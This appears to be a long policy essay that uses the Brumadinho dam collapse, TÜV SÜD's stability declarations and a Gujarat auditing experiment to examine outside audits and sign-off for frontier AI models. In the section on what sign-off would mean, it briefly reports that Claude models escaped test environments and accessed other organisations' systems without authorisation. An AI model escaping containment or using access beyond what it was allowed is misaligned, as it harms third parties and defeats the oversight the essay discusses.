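# What tailings dam safety reform suggests about independent technical sign-off for frontier AI models

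## Tailings dams, frontier models and the outside checks on each

A tailings dam is an embankment that holds back the wet, ground-up rock left after a mine has processed its ore. There are thousands of them, some more than a hundred metres high, and a bad failure sends a fast river of mud over people living or working below. Three such failures, in Canada in 2014 and in Brazil in 2015 and 2019, led the mining industry to accept more outside scrutiny. Many operators (the companies that control the dams) now commit to naming an engineer responsible for each dam's design, having independent experts review the dam, and grading it by how much harm its failure would cause.

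The companies that build the most powerful AI models are under pressure to accept outside scrutiny too. Six of them have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Hiring auditors does not guarantee that their reports can be believed, and much of mining's experience with such reports has been bad. One of the Brazilian dams had a current declaration of stability on the day it collapsed. The comparison between tailings dams and AI models is loose in several places, but it is useful because in both cases the company that creates the danger also knows the most about it and usually pays for the outside opinion.

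### Building on waste

The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020), the mining industry's main international code (the "tailings standard"), defines tailings as the processed rock or soil left after a mine separates out whatever it can sell. The mill grinds the ore to sand and silt, takes out the metal, and pumps the rest away as a slurry. The coarser grains settle near the discharge point, usually the dam itself, and form a gently sloping beach. The finest particles drift further and settle under the pond. This fine material is weaker than the coarse material and drains badly.

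A tailings dam grows along with the mine, whereas a dam for drinking water normally reaches its full height before the reservoir fills. The operator builds a low starter dam, fills the space behind it, adds a new section of wall, fills the new space, and repeats this for as long as the ore lasts. In downstream raising, each new section goes on the outer side of the wall, away from the waste, so the whole wall stands on natural ground and compacted fill. This takes a great deal of material, and each raise takes more than the last. In upstream raising, the new section goes on the inner side, on top of the beach of settled tailings. This is far cheaper because a small bank of fill gains the same height, but the tailings then have to serve as a foundation for the wall as well as the load it holds back.

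The dam that failed near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, is the best documented example of the method. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, traced its construction through ten raisings between 1976 and 2013, by which time it stood 86 metres high and 720 metres long. Builders took most of the material for each new bank from the beach beside the crest. The holes they left soon filled with unsorted tailings and became weak spots under the next raising. At the fourth raising, the designers set the wall back from its old line. This made the overall slope gentler but put the upper half of the dam over finer, weaker tailings and nearer to the pond. The starter dam had no internal drainage, and the drains added later could not make up for it. The panel had to reconstruct much of this from plans, because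 as-built drawings were missing or had never existed.

These decisions were all hard to undo. Anyone judging the tenth raising was also judging the nine below it and the waste under each.

### How solid ground turns to liquid

Tailings, like any sandy soil, get their strength mostly from friction between grains. Friction depends on how hard the grains press against each other, and this is where water comes in. The weight of the ground above pushes down on both the grains and the water in the gaps between them. Whatever part of the weight the water carries, the grains do not. Engineers write this as

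σ′ = σ − u

where σ is the total pressure from above, u is the water pressure, and σ′ is the "effective" pressure between grains. Frictional strength rises and falls in proportion to σ′.

If the ground above a certain depth presses down with 500 kilopascals and the water pressure there is 200, the grains press on each other with 300. If the water pressure jumps to 450 while the load above stays the same, the grains press on each other with only 50, and the material keeps one sixth of its strength.

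The water pressure can jump when a slope of loosely packed tailings strains even slightly. As the grains slide past each other, they collapse into a tighter arrangement, whereas densely packed grains would have to spread apart. If the gaps are full of water that cannot escape in time, the load carried by the grains shifts to the water, and the particles essentially float, as Robertson and colleagues describe it. The material loses most of its strength within moments and flows as a heavy liquid. Engineers call this liquefaction, and they add "static" or "flow" when no earthquake is needed to set it off. The same tailings can be strong in drained conditions, when water has time to seep away, and very weak in undrained conditions, when it does not.

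According to Robertson and colleagues, liquefaction brings down a dam only when four conditions hold together. The dam must contain loose, saturated material that tends to contract; its slope must already carry high stresses compared with the strength that would remain after liquefaction; some event must trigger the loss of strength; and enough of the dam must be in this state for the whole to give way. An upstream dam with poor drainage comes close to meeting every condition except the trigger, which can be small. At Brumadinho, the panel concluded that the trigger was slow internal creep combined with a slight weakening of the upper tailings after heavy rain.

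### The factor of safety

Engineers usually express how far a slope is from failing with one number, the factor of safety. It is the strength available to resist a slide divided by the load driving it:

factor of safety = resisting strength ÷ driving load

A slope's factor of safety, F, is its strength divided by the load on it, and the slope fails when F drops below 1. If the load stays the same, the slope fails once it has lost a share of its strength equal to 1 − 1/F. That share is about 8% at a factor of 1.09, 23% at 1.3 and 33% at 1.5. If the strength stays the same instead, the load would have to grow by 9%, 30% or 50%. Designers commonly aim for 1.5 in ordinary long-term conditions and accept about 1.3 in some harsher or temporary ones. Consultants calculated a factor of 1.09 for the Brumadinho dam under undrained conditions the year before it failed, which left almost no room for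 error, given how uncertain the strength of buried tailings is.

The factor of safety is a simple ratio, but engineers calculate it rather than measure it directly, and the most important input, strength, is partly a matter of judgement. The standard method assumes that each material has one definite strength and keeps it while deforming. It also averages over the whole surface along which the slope might slide, so the result can look acceptable even when part of that surface is already past its limit.

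Robertson and colleagues showed how much this can matter. Calculations from before the failure set the undrained strength of the tailings at 26% of the effective pressure from above, and gave a factor close to 1.0. The panel considered that result misleading, since a dam so near its limit ought to have shown cracks and movement, and this one showed neither. When the panel repeated the calculation with the peak strengths it had measured in the laboratory, which included the effect of iron oxide binding the grains together, the factor was close to 1.5. That result was also misleading, and more dangerous, because the bonds broke at very small strains and the tailings then lost most of their strength. The same dam, analysed by the same method, could therefore appear close to failure or meet the usual target depending on which strength the engineer judged appropriate, and anyone who relied on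 the factor alone was relying on that judgement.

An unsatisfactory safety calculation can stop construction only if someone acts on it. The designers of the fourth raising calculated safety factors below what they considered ideal and described seepage on the dam's face as "very unfavorable". The designers of the sixth raising reported safety factors lower than required, but both raisings went ahead.

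### Three failures and a standard

On 4 August 2014, the dam at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia gave way over a layer of clay in its foundation that its engineers had not recognised as weak. Water and tailings poured into nearby lakes, but nobody died. On 5 November 2015, the Fundão dam, an upstream structure in Minas Gerais, liquefied, killing 19 people and sending mud down the Doce river to the Atlantic. On 25 January 2019, the Brumadinho dam collapsed in under ten seconds and buried the mine's canteen and offices, killing 270 people.

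Two of these disasters, Fundão and Brumadinho, happened a little over three years apart in the same Brazilian state. Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, owned the Brumadinho dam and half of the company that ran Fundão. After Brumadinho, three organisations convened the Global Tailings Review to write an international standard: the International Council on Mining and Metals, which represents large mining companies; the United Nations Environment Programme; and the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors. The standard was published in August 2020. It is voluntary and does not replace national law. Its requirements apply to operators and were written so that an auditor could check each one.

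Much of the standard is about who answers for what. Four roles carry most of the weight.

| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Site engineer (Responsible Tailings Facility Engineer) | An engineer appointed by the operator for one site | Answers for the dam's integrity from day to day; runs the monitoring and passes the results to the engineer of record |
| Engineer of record | An engineering firm represented by a named senior engineer, or an in-house engineer | Answers for the design; confirms that the dam is designed, built and closed with due concern for its integrity |
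| Accountable executive | A senior manager directly answerable to the chief executive | Answers for the safety of the operator's dams; approves design criteria; may delegate tasks but not accountability |
| Independent review board | Outside experts with no past or present part in the dam's design or operation | Reviews design, construction, operation and risk throughout the dam's life |

This arrangement is clearer than what many mines had before, and it makes it hard for anyone involved to assume that someone else was in charge. But under the tailings standard, the accountable executive selects the site engineer and the engineer of record, appoints the review board, and receives its reports. The reviewers are "independent" in the sense that they have not worked on the dam. The operator still chooses them, and the standard gives them no separate way to report to a regulator or to the people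 living downstream. The main safeguard of their independence is their written assurance that they follow good practice in avoiding conflicts of interest.

### What sign-off would mean for an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, although its developer (the company that trains and releases it) did not build it specifically for any of these tasks. A frontier model from two years ago is no longer one today, so legislators who need a firmer definition use thresholds such as the amount of computing power used in training.

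Sign-off is called for when a frontier model's failure, like a dam's, could hurt many people who never agreed to the risk. Wrong or biased answers do harm, but not of this kind. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 gives a usable list of the harms that qualify. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in ways nobody intended. The first three mostly involve people misusing a model, while the last involves the model's own conduct and has already occurred. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar testing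 incidents.

Testing, auditing, certification and sign-off are different activities, but people use the terms almost interchangeably in discussions of AI oversight. The differences are fairly easy to see in dam safety.

An engineer pushes a cone into the tailings and records the resistance, and an outside evaluator tries to get a model to help with a nerve agent and counts how often it does. Someone still has to decide which results are acceptable before either measurement can be used to judge safety.

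An audit compares what an organisation does with what it is supposed to do. It might check whether a dam operator read its water-pressure gauges every month, as its manual required, or whether an AI developer ran the tests it had publicly promised to run. An organisation can pass an audit and still have a dangerous dam or model if the procedures themselves were inadequate.

Certification is a formal finding that an organisation or product conforms to a published standard. A mine certified against the tailings standard has an engineer of record and has held its reviews on time. Certification is therefore useful evidence about how the mine is managed, but only indirect evidence about whether the dam will hold.

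Sign-off goes further because it is a dated statement by an identified person or firm that a particular system meets a stated safety criterion, and others may rely on it. The closest equivalent in mining is the dam safety review, which is defined as a periodic examination that ends in a statement on the dam's safety. The tailings standard also supplies the criterion: a safe dam performs its function in normal and unusual conditions, imposes no unacceptable risk on people, property or the environment, and meets the applicable technical criteria. An equivalent statement for AI might be that a particular version of a model, released with specified safeguards, gives a novice no significant help towards a biological weapon, as measured by a specified method on a given date. If the statement turns out to be wrong, everyone will know who signed it. Much of the value of sign-off comes from this exposure,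 which is presumably also a large part of why people are reluctant to give it.

Developers, like operators of upstream dams, build in stages, and a favourable judgement on one stage does not carry over to the next. But the comparison fails in at least two ways. First, the factor of safety, whatever its weaknesses, compares strength with load in the same units, and zero margin has a physical meaning. Nobody has an equivalent for a model. A score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show how much pressure the model's safeguards will face or how much they can withstand. Second, a dam stays in one place and changes by a few metres a year, so its reviewer can inspect one structure with one valley below it. A developer can alter a model's safeguards overnight, and customers connect the model to tools and data that no reviewer has seen. The tailings standard allows five years between safety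 reviews even for the most dangerous dams, an interval that would span several generations of AI models.

### Outside checks on developers in December 2026

The most prominent current commitment is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Mascellino, the signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same thing. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes the problems they find.

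On paper, the last layer improves on the tailings standard, where the review board reports to an executive. An auditor with direct access to independent directors can take concerns to them when managers don't want to listen.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement, reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

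Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. The companies may want their auditors' advice while drafting the standards, which would be sensible, but the auditors would then be assessing rules they had helped to write. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no penalty for missing a date, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

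The auditors' role is not settled. In September they were to assess whether a company's controls were working, which is an audit in the sense above. By December the White House was describing someone hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous supervision of the models themselves. Neither description includes a statement, before a model's release, that it is safe enough to release.

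An executive order of June 2026 created a separate, voluntary framework for the federal government to review models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for this review in their release schedules. The order expressly disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless suggests that companies could come to feel obliged to take part.

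Binding law on outside review is mostly recent and mostly American, and its demands vary considerably. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they do not have to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same emphasis on disclosure. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey describes both laws, and a newer one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

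The European Union comes closer to requiring outside testing. Its AI Act has placed binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exception probably reflects a shortage of people who can do the work. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

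Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules for auditors' access, record retention and the publication of results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A yearly cycle is quick by the standards of dam safety but may well be too slow for AI, since a developer may release several models between audits. The Illinois audit also assesses the developer rather than each model.

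California and Virginia have started with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, sets standards for their independence, and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will establish standards and procedures for the organisations doing the verifying. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how it might license such organisations, with recommendations to follow. Mining had an easier start. The tailings standard requires an operator to appoint a competent engineer, and when it was written there was already an established profession to draw on, with its own training and decades of published argument about how dams fail. The Californian working groups have to decide what makes an AI auditor competent while developers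 are already hiring auditors.

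## Stability declarations and the independence of those who sign them

The owner of a mining dam in Brazil must tell the national regulator twice a year whether the dam is stable. The owner and an outside auditor both sign this stability declaration. In 2018 the auditor for the Brumadinho dam was the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification group. It signed positive declarations on 13 June and 26 September, and the dam collapsed four months after the second.

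Much of the public evidence about these signatures comes from Brazil's federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), which investigated TÜV SÜD and the dam's owner, Vale, under an anti-corruption law. CGU's *Relatório Final* on TÜV SÜD dates from August 2021, and its *Relatório Final* on Vale from December 2021. In both, the investigating committee concluded that the companies knew the declarations should have been negative, which both companies deny. The committee's findings concern only the honesty of the declarations. It did not try to settle whether the declarations contributed to the collapse or whether anyone could have prevented it.

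Anyone who treats a signature as evidence of safety is relying on five premises:

1. Outsiders cannot see the hazard for themselves.
2. The signer is competent and has access to the facts.
3. The signer would refuse to sign for something unsafe.
4. The operator cannot quietly find another signer after a refusal.
5. The statement is specific enough to be false.

Outsiders need a signature because they cannot see the hazard themselves. The other premises are the reasons to believe the signature. It loses most of its value if any one of them fails, and several failed at Brumadinho.

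### What the regulator could see

After the Fundão disaster, the regulator set up an online database where owners enter their stability declarations and a summary of each fortnight's inspection. The system uses these entries to rank the country's dams, and inspectors use the ranking to decide which to visit first. A positive declaration therefore makes a visit less likely. Vale argued that a negative declaration was only one of 21 items that could change the ranking. CGU accepted that a negative declaration might have changed nothing, but noted that it could have mattered because the dam already had other worrying features, including a high internal water level and people living below it.

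The regulator saw what owners reported, and an incident in June 2018 shows how much an owner could leave out. Vale was drilling long horizontal drains into the dam to lower the water inside. On 11 June, during work on the fifteenth drain, water pressure fractured the ground around the hole, and water carrying tailings came out of the dam. Vale's engineers supervised about ten contractors through the night as they piled up sandbags to hold it back. One engineer texted a colleague asking her to pray. Vale scored the seepage at 6 on its internal inspection form but at 0 in the report it sent to the regulator on 27 June, and its reports for the next two fortnights did not mention it either. The regulator found out only after the collapse, when it obtained Vale's internal documents.

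Vale answered that the report in question covered an inspection on 6 June, five days before the incident, and that consultants had judged the incident isolated, quickly controlled and harmless to the dam's stability. It also argued that reporting such events was at the owner's discretion. Cristina Malheiros, the Vale engineer responsible for the forms, testified that she had recorded the 6 internally to give the company a technical history, and that the problem was under control by the time she reported to the regulator.

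CGU largely accepted that the incident had done the dam no lasting harm. It objected to the score of 0 because that score means nothing happened, not that something happened and was now under control. Vale had thought the event serious enough to show to several outside consultants, but it denied the regulator the same opportunity. CGU (2022) records that its lawyers advised rejecting Vale's later appeal, which argued that an internal score of 6 could not by itself establish fraud.

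Vale's own directors were not much better informed. According to the inquiry that Vale commissioned after the collapse, which CGU quotes at length, presentations to the board and senior executives stressed that the dams had stability declarations but did not fully convey what the engineers knew about the dams' condition. Vale did not release the full text of the inquiry, so the public has only a summary, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*. The board committees that the White House accord asks AI developers to set up could easily be as poorly informed if they receive only the auditor's verdict.

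Outsiders can see more of a released AI model than of a dam. Anyone with an account can probe it, and hobbyists have often found ways around a new model's safeguards within days. But outsiders cannot probe a model before release, probe versions that the developer uses only internally, or see what staff noticed during training. In these cases they depend on the developer's own reports, much as the Brazilian regulator depended on Vale's.

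### An auditor who knew about the gaps

TÜV SÜD's engineers seem to have been competent. They calculated an undrained factor of safety of 1.09, lower than the figures in earlier audits, and TÜV SÜD later cited this as proof that it had used stricter criteria than its predecessors.

They had patchier access to the facts. TÜV SÜD delivered a 126-page audit to Vale in August 2018, between the two declarations. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019) describes its findings. Nobody had studied the foundation before building the dam. For some of the raisings, no records showed whether there were internal drains, and in many cases it was unclear whether the builders had followed the design. Cows had trampled most of the drainage tubes, and some of the siphons meant to keep air out of the drains were upside down. Earlier audits had pointed out nearly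 all of the maintenance problems, but Vale had not corrected them. The stability analysis depended on instrument readings that contradicted one another so badly that they were unreliable.

The regulator later argued that TÜV SÜD should have asked for more documents or carried out further tests. Vale replied that the auditor already had everything it needed. CGU did not settle the question because its case did not depend on the answer. Lack of access is a weak excuse either way, because the audit shows that TÜV SÜD knew enough to list what was missing, and it signed the second declaration a month after delivering that list.

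Some of this information was lost between the audit and the declaration. An audit can contain a hundred pages of warnings, but the regulator's ranking used the declaration, which is either positive or negative. The same can happen with AI developers' safety reports. A developer may publish a long, heavily qualified account of its tests, but most readers will remember only whether the model stayed below the danger threshold.

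### From 1.3 to 1.05

The clearest evidence about the willingness to refuse to sign is an email that Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD, sent to a colleague on 13 May 2018. He wrote that the study of liquefaction at the dam was nearly finished and that the dam would probably not pass, because its factor of safety would be below the minimum of 1.3. Strictly speaking, he added, the firm could not sign the declaration, and all work at the mine would have to stop immediately.

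A Vale coordinator had called a few days earlier to ask how the study was going. When he heard that the dam might fail, he promised that Vale would do everything it could to raise the factor of safety, such as lowering the water level and re-mining the tailings. Namba expected these measures to take at least two or three years. The coordinator also said that another Vale dam was failing its study, and that the firm responsible would sign anyway based on similar promises. That month TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale asking for material to support a signature. According to Vale's own inquiry, TÜV SÜD wanted commitments to future improvements, which did nothing to improve the dam's condition at the time.

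TÜV SÜD signed in June, two days after the accident with the drain. The factor of safety was still below the usual minimum, so its engineers adopted a minimum of 1.05. They cited a 2015 paper by Leshchinsky and Ambauen that compares two methods of calculating slope stability and does not propose a minimum for either. TÜV SÜD did not use this criterion for the other Vale dams it reviewed in the same period. Rodrigo Barbosa, an engineer at the consultancy Potamos, told police that he had searched for a precedent for 1.05, found none anywhere in the world, and called Namba to complain. Barbosa said Namba replied that he had had to lower the figure or the dam would not pass. The only source for this exchange is Barbosa's recollection, and Namba declined to testify in person, but the account closely fits the email of 13 May.

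The companies' best defence is that the Brazilian technical standard left the minimum safety factor for undrained conditions to the auditor's judgement. An expert opinion that Vale commissioned described this as normal international practice. TÜV SÜD added that 1.09 was enough for a dam no longer in use, that Vale's expert panel had found nothing critical, and that Vale had ignored many of TÜV SÜD's 17 safety recommendations. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian company still maintains that the declarations complied with the law, according to Mercado&Consumo.

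The engineers did have discretion, because the factor of safety for this dam depended heavily on the strength they chose for the tailings, as Robertson and colleagues showed. But CGU accused the companies of declaring something they did not believe, not of breaking a fixed limit. In their own messages, the engineers treated 1.3 as the minimum until the dam fell short of it. Vale's own witnesses gave the same figure, and one of them, Fernando Schnaid, thought even 1.3 was too low and that this kind of analysis called for 1.5.

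Vale also argued that its auditor could not have had a conflict of interest, because the questions were technical rather than subjective. If TÜV SÜD had followed its financial interest, Vale said, it would have refused to sign, since closing the dam would have created more work for it. This assumes that Vale would have given the new work to a firm whose refusal had just stopped its mine. CGU agreed with Vale's own inquiry and took the more obvious view that the benefit to TÜV SÜD was a good relationship with its client.

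Vale also thought it implausible that a company with TÜV SÜD's reputation would sign something it knew to be wrong. Economists often defend client-paid auditors on the same grounds, arguing that an auditor's reputation is worth much more than one client's fees. CGU answered with the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Reputation probably restrains auditors, but the loss of a client is immediate and certain, while a dam with too little safety margin may stand for decades.

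It is less clear that a refusal would have saved anyone. TÜV SÜD argued that a negative declaration would have led to the dam's closure and extra safety measures, but not to the evacuation of the people below it. That may be correct, and if so, the rules of the time limited what even an honest signer could have achieved.

### A change of auditors

Tractebel, an international engineering consultancy, was responsible for the dam's audits between September 2017 and March 2018, but Vale then gave the June declaration to TÜV SÜD. Potamos had worked in a consortium with TÜV SÜD to estimate the financial cost of a failure, but Vale chose TÜV SÜD over Potamos for an "as is" design, a technical description of the dam as it stood. CGU lists both decisions among its evidence of fraud.

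Ana Yoda, who had run Tractebel's audits, testified that 1.3 was the recognised figure and that anyone using a different one would need very good reasons. This suggests that Vale could not have counted on Tractebel to accept 1.05, although testimony given in 2021 is weak evidence of what the firm would have done in 2018.

The companies described both changes as ordinary business. Vale said it and Tractebel had made the decision together. TÜV SÜD said that firms often replace their auditors, and that Tractebel had simply copied earlier results while its own calculation produced a lower factor. Potamos's contract covered only the estimate of monetary risk, so Vale had no reason to press it for a declaration. The consortium ended when its work was complete, Vale found Potamos's next offer too expensive, and Potamos agreed that TÜV SÜD should continue alone.

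Some of this is persuasive, since an operator looking for a favorable number would not obviously choose the firm that produced a lower one. The evidence that Vale sought a favorable method is stronger. Its expert panel had advised against the way another consultancy, Geoconsultoria, estimated the strength of tailings. According to Vale's own inquiry, the company nevertheless had Geoconsultoria prepare arguments for that approach, and against the one Potamos and TÜV SÜD were using, to raise the factor before the June deadline.

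The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale, alleging that from 2016 onwards the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates (SEC, 2022). Vale denied the allegations (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims*, 2022).

Nobody outside Vale could have known whether the changes involving Tractebel and Potamos were routine or part of a search for a more obliging contractor. The June declaration carried TÜV SÜD's name and did not indicate that anyone else had been involved.

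### What "stable" meant

TÜV SÜD's audit concluded that the dam was stable against liquefaction because its factor of safety exceeded 1.05, a margin meant to cover errors in the calculation method. Emerman interprets this as a claim only that the factor was greater than 1, allowing for those errors. He points out that the larger source of error was incomplete knowledge of the tailings, which is why Canadian guidelines recommend a factor of at least 1.5.

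On this reading, the declaration was almost impossible to prove false. The dam was standing on the day TÜV SÜD signed, and its calculated factor of safety was slightly above the point of failure. After the disaster, TÜV SÜD (2019) said that the declaration described the dam's condition when it was sent to Vale, and that the accompanying report had told Vale to avoid drilling, heavy machinery and detonations. If a declaration covers only the day of signature, and holds only as long as the owner follows instructions in a separate document, almost no later event can prove it wrong. By contrast, a declaration that the undrained factor of safety was at least 1.3 would have been false when TÜV SÜD signed it, and anyone with the calculation could have shown that.

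Statements about AI models can be vague in the same way. "The model gives a novice no significant help towards a biological weapon" depends on what counts as significant. If the evaluator decides what counts after seeing the results, the statement is worth about as much as the 1.05. Many developers also write their own danger thresholds and can revise them. An auditor who checks a model against the developer's latest threshold may do the work honestly and still miss the most important decision, the choice of threshold. The obvious remedy is to fix the criterion, the model version, the safeguards and the expiry date before testing begins, and to have somebody other than the developer or its auditor approve any change.

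### What shopping for a signature does to its value

An invented example gives some idea of how much the signer's strictness matters. Suppose that 5% of dams are unsafe and that auditors sign for 95% of the safe ones, turning down the rest by mistake. If *u* is the share of unsafe dams, *m* the share of unsafe dams that get a signature, and *s* the share of safe dams that get one, then

chance that a signed dam is unsafe = (u × m) ÷ (u × m + (1 − u) × s)

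Among 10,000 dams, 500 are unsafe and 9,500 are safe. The results for different signers are as follows.

| Arrangement | Unsafe dams signed | Safe dams signed | Chance that a signed dam is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient signer, who passes 80% of unsafe dams | 400 | 9,025 | 4.2% |
| Strict signer, who passes 10% of unsafe dams | 50 | 9,025 | 0.55% |
| Owner may try up to three strict signers | 136 | 9,499 | 1.4% |
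| Owner tries a strict signer, then a lenient one | 410 | 9,476 | 4.1% |

A lenient signer's approval lowers the risk that a dam is unsafe only from 5% to 4.2%, while a strict signer's approval lowers it to about a ninth of its original level. If the owner can try three strict signers and show only the favourable answer, an unsafe dam has a 27% chance of getting through instead of 10%. More than half of the improvement in the odds remains, but the remaining risk is about two and a half times as high. One firm known to be lenient does far more damage, because an owner whom a strict signer has refused can go straight to it, and the public is then almost as badly off as if every signer were lenient.

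The calculation assumes that auditors make their mistakes independently. But they often work from the same data and textbooks, so they are likely to miss the same problems. A second or third attempt would therefore help the owner less. The figures are even more hypothetical for AI models, since nobody knows what share of frontier models is unsafe or how often evaluators would notice.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

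*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a very good experiment on whether auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

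Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into a control group of 240, which continued as before, and a treatment group of 233. For the treatment group, they changed several things at once over two years. They randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, so auditors knew their figures might be checked. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

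Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of reported readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms.

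The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can determine whether they tell the truth. It does not show which change caused this effect, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A reformer who adopts only the cheapest change cannot expect the same result.

The Gujarat auditors also cheated differently from TÜV SÜD. They reported false readings and left the legal limit alone, whereas TÜV SÜD reported its factor of 1.09 and lowered the limit. A second team repeating the Brumadinho calculation might have got 1.09 again and found nothing wrong. Repeat measurements can expose false readings only where someone other than the auditor has already set the limit, as Gujarat's regulator had for dust.

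Repeat testing could be easier for AI models than for factories. A second team can run the same tests on the same version of a model within days, if the developer keeps that version available and gives the team access. Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a good number of auditors who all knew how to measure dust. There are only a handful of frontier developers and, for some kinds of test, perhaps two or three qualified evaluators. A random draw would therefore often pick the firm that the developer would have hired anyway. Many of the false reports in Gujarat also came from auditors who could have measured correctly but had reasons not to. AI evaluators may be entirely honest and still have no reliable way to measure what matters. Better incentives would then help less than they did in Gujarat, because even honest reports would contain doubtful measurements.

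### Who chooses and pays the evaluators of AI models

The tailings standard deals with conflicts of interest mainly by barring reviewers who have worked on the dam. It also bars the contractor for one periodic safety review from carrying out the next. TÜV SÜD would probably not have qualified at Brumadinho under these rules, because it had a contract for the "as is" design when it signed, and a witness said it was also preparing options for taking the dam out of service. But Vale would still have selected the replacement reviewer.

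Vale defended TÜV SÜD's double role by arguing that dams are safer when one firm holds all the information about them. This argument has some merit. The industry now gives the job of holding that information to the engineer of record and leaves the independent review to others.

Developers that signed the accord will likewise hire their own auditors, and they have agreed to nothing that would stop an auditor from selling them other services. California's new register of AI auditors is meant to come with independence standards, which might eventually fill this gap.

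Most outside testing of frontier models so far has come from organisations with different sources of funding. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body and tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, is funded by donations. It says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Commercial firms such as the security company Irregular sell testing to developers.

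METR's arrangement removes the financial motive that CGU attributed to TÜV SÜD, but an evaluator also needs access, which only the developer can give. The developer decides which version the evaluator sees, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and often what the evaluator may publish. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because the company had shared confidential information. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot know what an unreviewed version would have contained. An evaluator that falls out with one developer may also lose a sixth of the developers it could evaluate, whereas a dam auditor who loses one client can look for others among hundreds of mining companies.

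Undisclosed funding can cast doubt on results even when nobody has signed off on anything. Epoch AI, a research group, developed a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know this until OpenAI announced impressive results on the test in December 2024. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. There was no evidence that OpenAI had misused its access, but people reasonably asked how far the results could be trusted, and changing the arrangement at that point could not resolve their doubts.

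### Pooled fees, assigned auditors and public dismissals

Pooling fees could loosen the link between developer and auditor. Each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and the fund would pay auditors a fixed rate whether or not the model passed. Pooling could also support evaluators who cannot raise donations. But it achieves little on its own if developers still choose their auditors, because an auditor who wants to work again still has a reason to please them. A flat fee also rewards auditors for doing as little as possible unless somebody checks their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. If the six largest developers run the fund together, they will have replaced six clients with one, which could be worse for an auditor who offends them.

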